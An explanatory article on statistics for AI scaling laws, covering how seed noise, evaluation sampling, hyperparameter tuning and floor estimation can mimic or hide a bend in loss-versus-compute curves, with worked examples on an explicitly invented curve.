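# Telling a real bend in an AI scaling curve from noise

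## Scaling curves and what counts as a bend

A neural scaling law is an empirical rule that relates an AI model's error to the resources used to train it. The resource that matters for budgeting is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, measured on text not used in training, so a lower loss is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2.60 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 13, compared with about 1 in 7 at 2.00 nats.

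Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion. Loss fell with compute along a power law, and they saw no departure from it at the large end. They noted that the trend must eventually level off, because natural language is partly unpredictable for any model.

Developers extend scaling curves to plan larger training runs. Sometimes a new model's loss is higher than expected, and they have to decide whether the curve has bent. A bend is a lasting change in how fast loss falls with compute, so one high result is not enough to establish it.

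### The power law and its floor

The form in common use has three constants:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

C is training compute. E is the floor, or irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. The reducible loss is L − E; A sets its size, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted this form to models of images, video and mathematics, and the fit was often close even where the reducible loss was much smaller than the floor. They interpreted E as an estimate of the data's entropy, the randomness that even a perfect predictor could not predict. They could not yet estimate E meaningfully for ordinary language.

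Subtract the floor, take logarithms, and the formula becomes

log(L − E) = log A − a·log C

which is a straight line. So a chart with the logarithm of compute along the bottom and the logarithm of reducible loss up the side shows a line that drops by a for every decade of compute (a decade being a tenfold range). That drop is the slope. The argument also runs backwards: Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, start from a constant slope on those axes, integrate it, and get the power law. "Straight on log-log axes" and "power law" are the same claim, provided the floor has come off first.

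No theorem requires the line to stay straight. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the scaling law as a local empirical model that holds over a large but finite range and may have different slopes in different regimes.

A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) keeps only the configuration with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fits the curve to those results. Each point therefore shows the best result someone achieved at that level of compute, and a badly tuned run at the high end raises its point just as a bend would.

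The exponent in compute follows from how loss depends on model size and data separately. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. (This A is a different constant from the one above.) The middle term is the penalty for having a finite model, the last one the penalty for training it on finite data. Training costs about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and with C fixed a larger model has to make do with less text. Put D = C/(6N) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. The best split then satisfies

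αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so the two penalties keep a fixed ratio as compute grows. It follows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and that both penalties shrink at the same rate, with exponent

a = αβ/(α+β)

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expression. It comes to about 0.15 with Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. Their values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, give about 0.18.

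Kaplan and colleagues' own compute exponent was 0.050, but they fitted the whole loss without subtracting a floor, which explains most of the apparent contradiction. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one, from the same data.

### One invented curve, two bends

Real curves come with noise and gaps, so it is easier to see what a bend does on an invented one:

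L = 1.80 + 0.80·(C/10^20)^(−0.15)

The numbers are made up but plausible. The floor is close to the 1.82 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, and the exponent is about what Hoffmann and colleagues' fit implies. Loss is 2.60 at 10^20 FLOP and about 2.00 at 10^24. For comparison, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

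Now suppose the slope halves from 0.15 to 0.075 and stays there. In one version the change comes at 10^22 FLOP, and in the other at 10^23.6 (about 4 × 10^23) FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, no bend | Loss, bend at 10^22 | Loss, bend at 10^23.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.600 | 2.600 | 2.600 |
| 10^22 | 2.201 | 2.201 | 2.201 |
| 10^23 | 2.084 | 2.137 | 2.084 |
| 10^24 | 2.001 | 2.084 | 2.015 |
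| 10^25 | 1.942 | 2.039 | 1.981 |

At 10^24 FLOP, the early bend leaves loss about 0.083 above the straight curve, which reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute, at 10^23 FLOP. The late bend leaves loss only about 0.014 too high, because it began less than half a decade of compute earlier. But it halves the slope too, so it is just as bad for anyone paying for the next few decades of compute. The gap at the last point depends on where the slope changed as well as how much it changed.

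The plainest reason to care about a bend is financial. By Zhao and Ren's formula, halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/a) times the compute, where a is the slope. That is about 100 times the compute at a slope of 0.15 and about 10,000 times at 0.075. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and spending on that scale buys far less improvement at the lower slope.

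Bends also matter to forecasters, who extend a curve at its current slope, so the error from a missed bend grows with each tenfold increase in scale. (Trends over calendar time can also bend, including upwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a near doubling in the growth rate of its capability index.) Many frontier developers have tied their safeguards to measured capabilities, so a developer that mistakes one run's unusually high loss for a slowdown may have those safeguards ready too late. Loss is an imperfect guide here, though, because smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, as Kaplan and colleagues warned.

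### What else looks like a bend

Suppose the run at 10^24 FLOP has a loss of 2.015 when the invented curve predicted 2.001. The late bend could explain the gap, but so could a one-off shift in level or random noise. A chart drawn without subtracting the floor would seem to flatten even if the run had matched the prediction.

When a curve's slope becomes shallower, the gap between it and the original trend keeps growing well past the bend. In the invented case, the gap grows from 0.014 at 10^24 to 0.039 at 10^25. It keeps widening until about four orders of magnitude past the bend, when both curves are so near the floor that it starts to close. On a log-log plot of reducible loss, the two lines never come back together.

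Kaplan and colleagues predicted a bend of this kind. In their fits, compute-efficient training used so little additional data as compute C grew that the data limit let loss fall only as C^(−0.03), while their compute law had it falling as C^(−0.050). The two lines crossed near 10^4 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, so the compute law had to fail at or before that point. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that data should grow in step with model size, roughly as C^0.5. At that rate, the older data law, whose exponent was 0.095, limits the slope to about 0.048, close to the original 0.050. This is rough arithmetic across two sets of fits, but it suggests that the predicted bend came largely from how Kaplan and colleagues split compute between model and data. Hoffmann and colleagues also reported curvature along their own frontier of lowest loss.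 Lines fitted to the first, middle and last third of the points gave different projections, and they left this for future work.

A shift in level moves the curve once without changing its slope. If reducible loss were 7% higher from 10^23.6 FLOP onwards, the gap at 10^24 would be the same 0.014, but by 10^25 it would have shrunk to 0.010. Design changes often have this effect. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026), summarising earlier work across translation, language, images and speech, reports that many architectural choices mainly rescale the multiplier in front of the power law, while the exponent depends strongly on the task. Changing the test text can also shift the level. Kaplan and colleagues found that their models' loss was higher by a roughly constant amount on text unlike the training data, which corresponds to a higher floor in the formula.

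A loss curve flattens as it nears its floor, even if its exponent stays the same. On the invented curve, raw loss falls by 0.23 in the first decade and by 0.08 in the fourth, with the exponent fixed at 0.15 throughout. On log-log axes, the apparent slope of raw loss falls from 0.046 at 10^20 to 0.015 at 10^24, a threefold flattening without a real bend. Henighan and colleagues mean only this flattening when they write that the loss trend "bends" where the irreducible part takes over. Even in that flat region, their image models kept getting better at classification after further training, following a separate power law. Subtracting the floor removes the apparent bend, but only if the floor is about right, and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving it out can understate exponents by more than a factor of two.

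Lastly, a run can end with a high loss by chance. Two runs with the same recipe end at slightly different losses if their random starting values or the order of their data differ, and after an unlucky run the next should fall back on the line. Not every stray point is due to chance, though. Besiroglu and colleagues' reconstruction has five runs near 10^19 FLOP with losses up to 70% above those of models with similar budgets. All five had very few training tokens for their size, but why their losses were quite so high remained unclear. Besiroglu and colleagues dropped them from the main fit and checked that the data still did not support the fit they were criticising when these runs were included.

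At 10^25 FLOP, the gap should be 0.039 if the curve has a late bend, 0.010 if its level shifted, and zero if the earlier run was unlucky. Checking this requires a run with ten times the compute of the one that raised the question, and at the frontier nobody has done that run yet.

### Null hypotheses, errors and power

Without the larger run, researchers must use statistics to decide whether a bend is real. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation, which they keep unless the data are hard to reconcile with it. For scaling curves, the null hypothesis is that there is no bend.

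The choice of null hypothesis matters. Biologists have long held that an animal's metabolic rate grows as its mass to the power 3/4. In *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, Dodds, Rothman and Weitz instead took 2/3 as their null, the exponent given by simple dimensional analysis, and found little evidence for rejecting it in data on mammals and birds. They also saw a possible break among the larger mammals, where the exponent seemed to rise. Failing to reject 2/3 does not prove it, since the data may also have been compatible with other values.

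The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically change if someone repeated the experiment with fresh data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated their standard errors by 4,000 times drawing 240 points at random from their 240, with repeats allowed, and refitting the formula. Their null hypothesis was that Hoffmann and colleagues' published values were right. The refitted floor was 1.817 with a standard error of 0.03, so the published 1.693 is about four standard errors away. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, and the cause turned out to be fitting software that had stopped too early. The exponent for model size differed from the published one by less than half a standard error, so the data give no reason to prefer either value.

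Hoffmann and colleagues reported one confidence interval about fifty times narrower than Besiroglu and colleagues' refit supported. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of runs, so Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would have required some 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

A test's false-positive rate is how often it reports a bend when there is none, and its power is how often it reports a bend of a given size when there is one. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate samples of small training runs. The fits agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely, as did their forecasts far beyond the data. The researchers attribute this to a lack of statistical power, not to the absence of a scaling law.

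Suppose that repeated runs on the invented curve at 10^24 FLOP scatter around their true value with a standard deviation of 0.01 (a round number for illustration), and that the no-bend curve is known exactly, which it never is in practice. An analyst announces a bend whenever a single run lands more than 0.02 above that curve. The false-positive rate is then about 2%. Power is practically 100% against the early bend, with its gap of 0.083, but only about 29% against the late bend, where the slope halves at 10^23.6 FLOP. A run that stays within the threshold is only about 1.4 times as likely on a straight curve as on one with the late bend, so it is weak evidence that the curve is still straight. A run above the threshold could result from a shift in level just as easily as from a bend.

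## Measuring the noise between training runs

The 29% power in that example is based on an assumed scatter of 0.01 between repeated runs. If the threshold stays two standard deviations above the curve, the same test would detect the late bend more than 99% of the time with a scatter of 0.003, and about 42% of the time with a scatter of 0.008. So before testing for a bend, a developer has to find out how much the loss varies by chance between repeated runs.

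A scaling curve describes a recipe's average loss over all the random choices in training and all text of the relevant kind. The developer sees one run, scored on one sample of text at one moment near the end of training, and the choice of run, sample and moment each adds noise. Imperfect tuning also adds error, but it can only raise the loss, so it needs separate treatment.

### Starting values and data order

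A training program uses a random-number generator to set a model's starting values and the order of its training data, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. To measure seed noise, researchers train the same model several times, changing only the seed, and take the standard deviation of the final losses.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues measured this noise in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026), for a European project that builds open language models. They trained a model with about 50 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, once with each of five random seeds, using the best learning rate and batch size they had found. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size sets how much text goes into each update.) The losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027. Removing the part they attributed to the finite test text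 left 0.00267, so almost all of the scatter came from the seeds. Seed noise was up to three times larger at higher learning rates or smaller batch sizes, probably because the updates were noisier. A noise estimate therefore applies only to the training settings used to measure it, and a developer who changes the learning rate should measure the noise again.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure about three times as large for a bigger model. The model had 300 million parameters but only 200 million tokens of training text, which the tuned recipe repeated 16 times. Five runs that differed in both starting values and data order had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Five that differed only in starting values had 0.0076, and five that differed only in data order had 0.0072. If the two sources were independent and additive, the combined figure would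 be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105. The measured figure was smaller, and either source alone produced nearly all of the scatter. Kim and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that a small disturbance can send training down a different path, after which a second disturbance adds little. A developer can therefore vary both at once without measuring them separately.

These estimates are rough. If final losses follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation from five runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The interval is 0.0016 to 0.0077 for the OpenEuroLLM figure and 0.0049 to 0.024 for the one from Kim and colleagues. These intervals overlap, so the threefold difference could be partly due to chance. Twenty runs would narrow the interval to between 0.76 and 1.46 times the estimate.

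*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports still larger differences, but in training loss averaged over the run rather than in final held-out loss. Across repeated runs of a model with 124 million parameters, the average gap between pairs of runs was 0.011 when the starting values changed and 0.016 when the data order changed. Both figures use smoothed training loss and cover all of training after warm-up. Two losses drawn from the same normal distribution differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, so the figures would be slightly smaller if converted to standard deviations. More importantly, runs with different data orders process different text at any given step, and some passages are harder than others, which probably inflates the 0.016. Neither figure shows how far apart the runs end on held-out text.

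The scatter may also be asymmetric. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 111-million-parameter model with five seeds at each of many settings. They found very little variation except when they held the learning rate constant at its highest value. At that setting, the loss sometimes spiked during training, and some runs never fully recovered. A normal distribution fitted to the runs without spikes would badly underestimate the chance of such a high final loss. Before treating a high final loss as ordinary variation, a developer should check the run's loss curve for spikes.

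Some research groups use a single seed for a series of runs, as Ajroldi and colleagues did for their main experiments. This makes runs of the same model easier to compare. But models of different sizes need different starting values, so each point on the scaling curve has its own chance error, which the shared seed hides.

It is unclear whether seed noise in loss shrinks with scale. The bigger model in the comparison above was noisier, but it was also trained on less than one token of distinct text per parameter, against about 120 for the OpenEuroLLM model, and the recipes differed in most other ways too. A cleaner test would repeat runs at two or three sizes under one recipe. Until someone has done that for the recipe in question, it is safer to assume constant noise than to project a decline.

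### The held-out text

Even a fixed model has no single measured loss, because a different sample of held-out text would give a slightly different average. The standard error of that average is

standard error = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of loss between text sequences and n is the number of sequences. Ajroldi and colleagues used 204,800 sequences, about 0.84 billion tokens, and got a standard error of 0.00063 for the small model. That implies a spread of roughly 0.29 nats between sequences. This source of noise does shrink with scale: larger models, and models trained on more tokens, had smaller standard errors on the same text.

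Noise from the choice of test text also takes the least compute to reduce, since scoring text takes far less than training. Kim and colleagues used only 1,024 sequences. With the same spread between sequences, their standard error would be about 0.009, slightly more than their seed noise. This error would leave the differences between their models almost unchanged, because they scored every model on the same text and a hard sample would raise all the losses together.

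The same reasoning suggests that Ajroldi and colleagues subtracted slightly too much, because their five runs also shared a test set. The correction changed their result by only about 3%, so this hardly matters. Sampling error would matter much more if a developer scored an old series of runs on one small test set and the newest run on another, because all of that error would then affect the comparison between the new run and the old ones. The developer could avoid this by scoring the old models again on the new test set.

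### The last checkpoints as a stand-in for seeds

Repeating a very large training run five times to measure its standard deviation is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines a cheaper substitute, the variation in loss and test scores between checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save during training. Measuring this variation requires no extra training.

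To see whether the wobble is correlated with seed noise, they trained 20 billion-parameter models. Ten differed in starting values and ten in data order. They scored the models on benchmarks (tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming) and averaged each run's last few scores before comparing runs, so that checkpoint wobble would not count as seed noise. Benchmarks with more scatter between seeds also had more wobble across the final checkpoints of a single run. The squared correlation was 0.82 for starting values and 0.86 for data order.

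A high correlation is good evidence that the wobble can rank benchmarks by how noisy they are, but a test for a bend needs the size of the seed noise, which the correlation does not establish. If seed noise were always three times the wobble, the correlation would be perfect, yet using the wobble as a stand-in would understate the noise by a factor of three. There is reason to expect a gap of this kind in loss, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, often close to zero. The last updates then barely change the model, so neighbouring checkpoints become nearly identical, while runs with different seeds still differ from each other. The wobble at the end of such a run would probably understate seed noise, whatever the model's size.

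A developer can partly correct for this by repeating a small run with several seeds, measuring the ratio of seed noise to checkpoint wobble, and multiplying a large run's checkpoint wobble by that ratio. This assumes that the ratio holds across scales and that the small and large runs lower the learning rate in the same way. The developer also has to remove any steady improvement across the last checkpoints before measuring the wobble, or it will count as noise.

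When Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of the last checkpoints of the small models they used to forecast a 13-billion-parameter model's performance, the forecasts improved on 20 of 30 benchmarks. However, averaging reduces only the variation between checkpoints within a run and doesn't correct for an unlucky seed.

The billion-parameter runs took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP each, and they show the noise in benchmark scores, not in held-out loss. The loss measurements from Ajroldi and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues come from runs of 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP. Applying either loss figure to a run of 10^24 FLOP requires extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude of compute. Most developers would not trust the scaling curve itself that far.

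### Tuning error only raises loss

Before training starts, developers choose the learning rate, the batch size and other settings, known as hyperparameters. For each model size and amount of data, some combination gives the lowest average loss. Near that combination, the loss surface is shaped roughly like a bowl, so setting a hyperparameter too high or too low raises the loss. Seed noise averages out over repeated runs, but this tuning error does not, because runs that share a poor learning rate will all have a higher loss.

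Noise from a limited search over training settings can be much larger than seed noise. Lourie and colleagues tested its effect on scaling laws by drawing random combinations of settings for models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They fitted a law to the best results at each size, then checked it against the best larger models, of up to 268 million parameters, from their full search. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, there was still too much error to fit one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but its forecasts were imprecise, and they became accurate only with 256. Other choices that researchers debate, such as how to count parameters, made little difference by comparison.

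Small models are particularly hard to tune. Among 4-million-parameter models, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% among 134-million-parameter models. Four random tries would miss that target 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger, and it would take 16 tries at the smaller size to match the larger model's odds. The target is also loose. If a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, a hundred times the seed noise in the OpenEuroLLM runs.

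Lourie and colleagues give a rule for how the error falls with more tries:

expected tuning error ∝ M^(−2/γ)

M is the number of random combinations, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning how many independent directions in the space of settings still affect the loss near its minimum. With M random points in γ dimensions, the closest one to the optimum is at a distance proportional to M^(−1/γ), and on a bowl-shaped surface the extra loss grows with the square of that distance. Raising M from 16 to 256 therefore cuts the extra loss by a factor of 4 if γ is 4, and by a factor of 256 if γ is 1. In the experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew.

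Large runs can still have poor settings, even though they are easier to tune, because they get far less tuning. Bergsma and colleagues note that frontier models can't be tuned at full scale, so developers choose the settings on small models and transfer them to large ones. Suppose every run on the invented curve up to 10^23 FLOP has the best possible settings, and the run at 10^24 has settings that raise its loss by 0.014 nats. Its loss will be 2.015, exactly what the late bend would produce. If the settings get a little worse with every further step in scale, the gap will keep growing, as it would after a real bend.

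Kim and colleagues produced a false bend of this kind. When they tuned the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero) separately for each model size, loss fell smoothly along a power law from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the number of passes that was best for the smallest model and retuned only the other two settings, loss levelled off much sooner. Anyone who saw only that curve could easily have concluded that larger models had stopped helping. When they instead kept the smallest model's weight decay, loss did not even fall consistently with size. These curves plot loss against model size at a fixed amount of data, not against compute, and heavy repetition of the data makes these settings unusually important.

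In ordinary training, Bergsma and colleagues compared lowering the learning rate to zero with lowering it to a tenth of its peak, which had long been the standard choice. The standard choice gave a loss 0.67% higher at 610 million parameters and 1.56% higher at 1.7 billion. On a loss of 2.00, a 1.56% increase would be 0.031 nats, about twice the gap that the late bend leaves at 10^24 FLOP.

Spending equal effort at every scale does not remove the problem, because it leaves the small runs worse tuned than the large ones. Suppose tuning error on the invented curve is 0.03 at 10^20 FLOP, 0.01 at 10^21 and zero from there on. If the floor is known, a line through the first two points has a slope of 0.158 instead of 0.150. Extended to 10^24, the line predicts a loss about 0.008 too low, so a perfectly tuned run there will seem to have fallen short. Keeping the remaining error similar at every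 scale, relative to the reducible loss, protects against a false bend. This requires many more tuning runs for the small models, which is practical because each run uses little compute. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million.

A large search introduces a subtler bias in the opposite direction. When several combinations are about equally good, the one with the lowest measured loss is usually one that had a lucky seed. With ten equally good combinations and seed noise of 0.003, the winner's measured loss will on average be 0.0046 below its true level. The frontier run gets only one attempt, so it looks worse by comparison. When Ajroldi and colleagues repeated a search with four different seeds, the winning batch size switched between 32 and 64 depending on the seed. Fitting a smooth bowl-shaped curve to all the results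 and taking its lowest point gave more consistent choices. The simplest way to remove the bias from the loss estimate is to retrain the winning combination with new seeds and average only the new results.

A developer can estimate tuning error from a finished search by drawing smaller random subsets of its tries and comparing their best losses with the best loss of the full search. If the best of 32 tries is typically 0.02 higher than the best of 64, the best loss is still falling as tries are added. The developer should include this error in the analysis as a possible upward shift in loss at each scale, separate from the noise estimate.

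### From loss to the scale of the test

For the noise itself, independent sources combine by adding their variances, so seed noise of 0.003 and sampling error of 0.001 give √(0.003² + 0.001²), or 0.0032. The largest source dominates, and there is little point in reducing the others much below it. The combined figure is in nats, however, while tests for a change in slope usually work with the logarithm of reducible loss. A small change s in L changes the natural logarithm of L − E by s/(L − E), and dividing by ln 10 = 2.303 turns that into a base-10 logarithm:

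noise in log10 reducible loss ≈ s/(L − E)/2.303

On the invented curve, where E is 1.80, noise of 0.003 at a loss of 2.00 becomes 0.003/0.20/2.303 = 0.0065. At 10^20 FLOP, where the loss is 2.60, the same noise becomes 0.0016. The table shows the converted noise along the curve, starting from values close to those of Ajroldi and colleagues (0.003) and Kim and colleagues (0.008).

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Log10 noise if s = 0.003 | Log10 noise if s = 0.008 |
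|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.800 | 0.0016 | 0.0043 |
| 10^22 | 0.401 | 0.0032 | 0.0087 |
| 10^24 | 0.201 | 0.0065 | 0.0173 |
| 10^25 | 0.142 | 0.0092 | 0.0244 |

The same seed noise is four times as large relative to reducible loss at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^20, because much less reducible loss remains. The late bend raises the log10 of reducible loss at 10^24 by 0.030 (0.4 of a decade at a slope shallower by 0.075). That is 4.6 standard deviations with the smaller noise figure and 1.7 with the larger. Whether one run could reveal such a bend, or how many runs it would take, therefore depends largely on the noise a developer measures.

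It also affects how much weight each point should get in a fit. Standard least squares weights all points equally, which is right only if they are equally noisy. Here the variance at 10^24 is 16 times that at 10^20, so the point at 10^24, which is usually the one that prompts talk of a bend, should get a sixteenth of the weight of the point at 10^20. If seed noise turned out to shrink with scale, the difference in weight would be smaller.

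The conversion depends on the floor, which is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues refitted their power law with three different seeds and found that the estimated floor moved by up to 0.02. The standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit was 0.03. An error of 0.03 in the invented curve's floor would change the noise at 10^24 from 0.0065 to between 0.0056 and 0.0076. But it would move the point itself by 0.06 or 0.07, about ten times the noise, and repeating the runs at 10^24 would not reveal the mistake. The point at 10^20 would move by less than 0.02.

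## Choosing the no-bend curve to test against

In the invented example, the no-bend curve came before the runs. A developer starts with real runs and has to choose a formula, fit it to the smaller runs and extend it to the frontier. Whether there is a gap at the frontier, and how large it is, depends on the formula.

Testing against the wrong no-bend curve can make data without a bend look as though the slope had halved. Suppose a developer has noiseless runs on the invented curve at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of total loss without subtracting a floor. Extended to 10^24 FLOP, the line predicts a loss of 1.917. The next run has a loss of 2.001, which is exactly on the invented curve but 0.084 above the prediction. When the slope really did halve at 10^22 FLOP, the gap at 10^24 was nearly the same, at 0.083.

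### What each curve counts as "no bend"

Four formulas are serious candidates, and each has its own meaning of "no bend".

| Curve | Formula | What "no bend" means |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log loss | log L = b − a·log C | Log total loss falls at a constant rate |
| Power law with a floor | log(L − E) = b − a·log C | Log reducible loss falls at a constant rate |
| Quadratic in log compute | log L = b − a·log C + c·(log C)² | The slope changes, but at a steady rate |
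| Coupled form | L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k | One smooth formula in model size and data covers every run |

The straight line in log loss is the easiest no-bend curve to reject, because any curve with a positive floor flattens on those axes. The line does little harm over a roughly tenfold range of compute where loss is well above the floor, but it can fit badly over longer ranges. For six models from the Pythia family, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that leaving out the floor raised the mean squared error of the fit almost tenfold.

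A quadratic allows for gradual flattening without estimating a floor. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict how a scene changes as a robot acts, includes a second-order power law among the curves it compares. A quadratic fitted to the invented curve at five points from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP comes within 0.004 nats of every point. It extrapolates poorly, though, because a parabola that flattens must eventually turn upwards. This one reaches its minimum near 10^25.6 FLOP, beyond which its predicted loss rises with compute. Even at 10^25 FLOP its prediction is 0.020 nats too high, so a test against it would miss about half of the 0.039 gap that the late bend leaves there. A quadratic is therefore better for finding curvature within the measured range than for judging a run beyond it.

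The coupled form changes how model size N and training tokens D combine. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds a separate penalty for each, so more data helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) raises the sum of the two penalties to a power k and fits k along with the other constants. Setting k = 1 gives the old formula. In the paper's runs, the old formula's errors formed a saddle shape across the grid of model sizes and token counts. They were small in the middle and large, with opposite signs, towards the corners, where models had unusually much or unusually little data for their size.

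Whether this matters for a bend depends on how the developer chose N and D. If every run uses the best split of its compute, the two penalties shrink together, and reducible loss falls as C to the power −kαβ/(α+β). That is still a straight line on log-log axes, so k changes the slope but creates no bend. Trouble starts when the frontier run has a different ratio of tokens to parameters from the smaller runs. On three held-out runs near 10^22 FLOP, well outside the fitted grid, the additive formula missed by 5.2% on average and the coupled one by 0.7%. On a loss of 2.00, 5.2% is about 0.10 nats, more than the early bend leaves at 10^24. (On a second set of runs the two formulas did about equally well at the far end, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%, so the advantage isn't universal.)

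A developer can't choose the no-bend curve using only runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows this for Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which also couples model size and data. If the exponents for size and data are equal, predictions at a fixed ratio depend on only two combinations of the formula's four constants. The other combinations affect predictions only when the ratio changes, which may not happen until the frontier run.

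Whether a slow change in slope counts as a bend is also a matter of definition, which more data can't settle. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula becomes a floor plus two power laws in compute, with exponents α/2 and β/2. Its slope drifts slowly from the steeper exponent towards the shallower one. This drift is not usually called a bend, but *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* fits a formula of the same shape and calls it a broken power law. A developer who wants to announce a bend therefore has to say beforehand how much drift counts as ordinary.

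### A wrong floor looks like a bend

Even a developer who picks the right formula still has to estimate the floor. If the true floor is E and the developer subtracts E′ instead, the slope on a log-log plot becomes

apparent slope = a·(L − E)/(L − E′)

When E′ is too low, the denominator is too large by a fixed amount. This has little effect at the left end of the chart, where reducible loss is large, but a big effect at the right end, where little reducible loss remains. The table applies the formula to the invented curve, whose true slope is 0.150 throughout.

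| Floor subtracted | Slope at 10^20 | Slope at 10^22 | Slope at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 1.70 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| 1.77 | 0.145 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| 1.80 (true) | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 1.83 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.176 |

Setting the floor too low, at 1.70, makes the slope appear to fall by a quarter over four orders of magnitude. An error of this size is realistic. Judging by Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the floor that Hoffmann and colleagues published was too low by roughly this amount, and it went uncorrected for two years. A floor that is too high makes progress seem to accelerate.

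Conversely, a floor that is free to move can hide a real bend. The next table shows how far each noiseless run from the two bent curves deviates from a least-squares fit of a no-bend power law with a free floor.

| Compute (FLOP) | Early bend: run minus fit | Late bend: run minus fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| 10^21 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| 10^22 | −0.013 | 0.000 |
| 10^23 | +0.006 | −0.005 |
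| 10^24 | 0.000 | +0.003 |

For the late bend, the fit has a floor of 1.84 and an exponent of 0.164. Every run is within 0.005 of it, and the run at 10^24, which was 0.014 above the true curve, is only 0.003 above this one. With seed noise between 0.003 and 0.008, most people would see nothing wrong with this fit. Its floor is 0.04 too high, but that would not look suspicious either, because it is not much more than the standard error of 0.03 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit. The early bend is easier to spot, because fitting it requires a floor of 2.02, which is 0.22 too high, and the curve still misses by 0.013 in the middle of the range.

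A wrong floor is hard to distinguish from a bend because both can flatten the right-hand end of the curve. In principle, a wrong floor changes the slope a little everywhere, while a bend changes it in one place. Telling them apart requires accurate runs in the middle of the range, or runs close enough to the floor to determine its value. But runs close to the floor are the noisiest once converted to log reducible loss.

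*A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) gives a more general reason to distrust fitted floors. Ignatov simulated curves with a floor of exactly zero, then fitted them with the usual power law plus a floor. The fitted floor made up from 1% to 98% of the error, depending on the curve's shape. Ignatov also examined 117 published curves of error against compute, model size and other resources, covering language and many other tasks. The median fitted floor was 96% of the error, which a curve with no floor can also produce. The fitted floor mostly reflects the curve's shape over the measured range, even for language, where some positive floor is nearly certain. Ignatov compares the floor to the share of patients a treatment cures, which a trial with short follow-up cannot establish because cured patients look like those who will relapse later.

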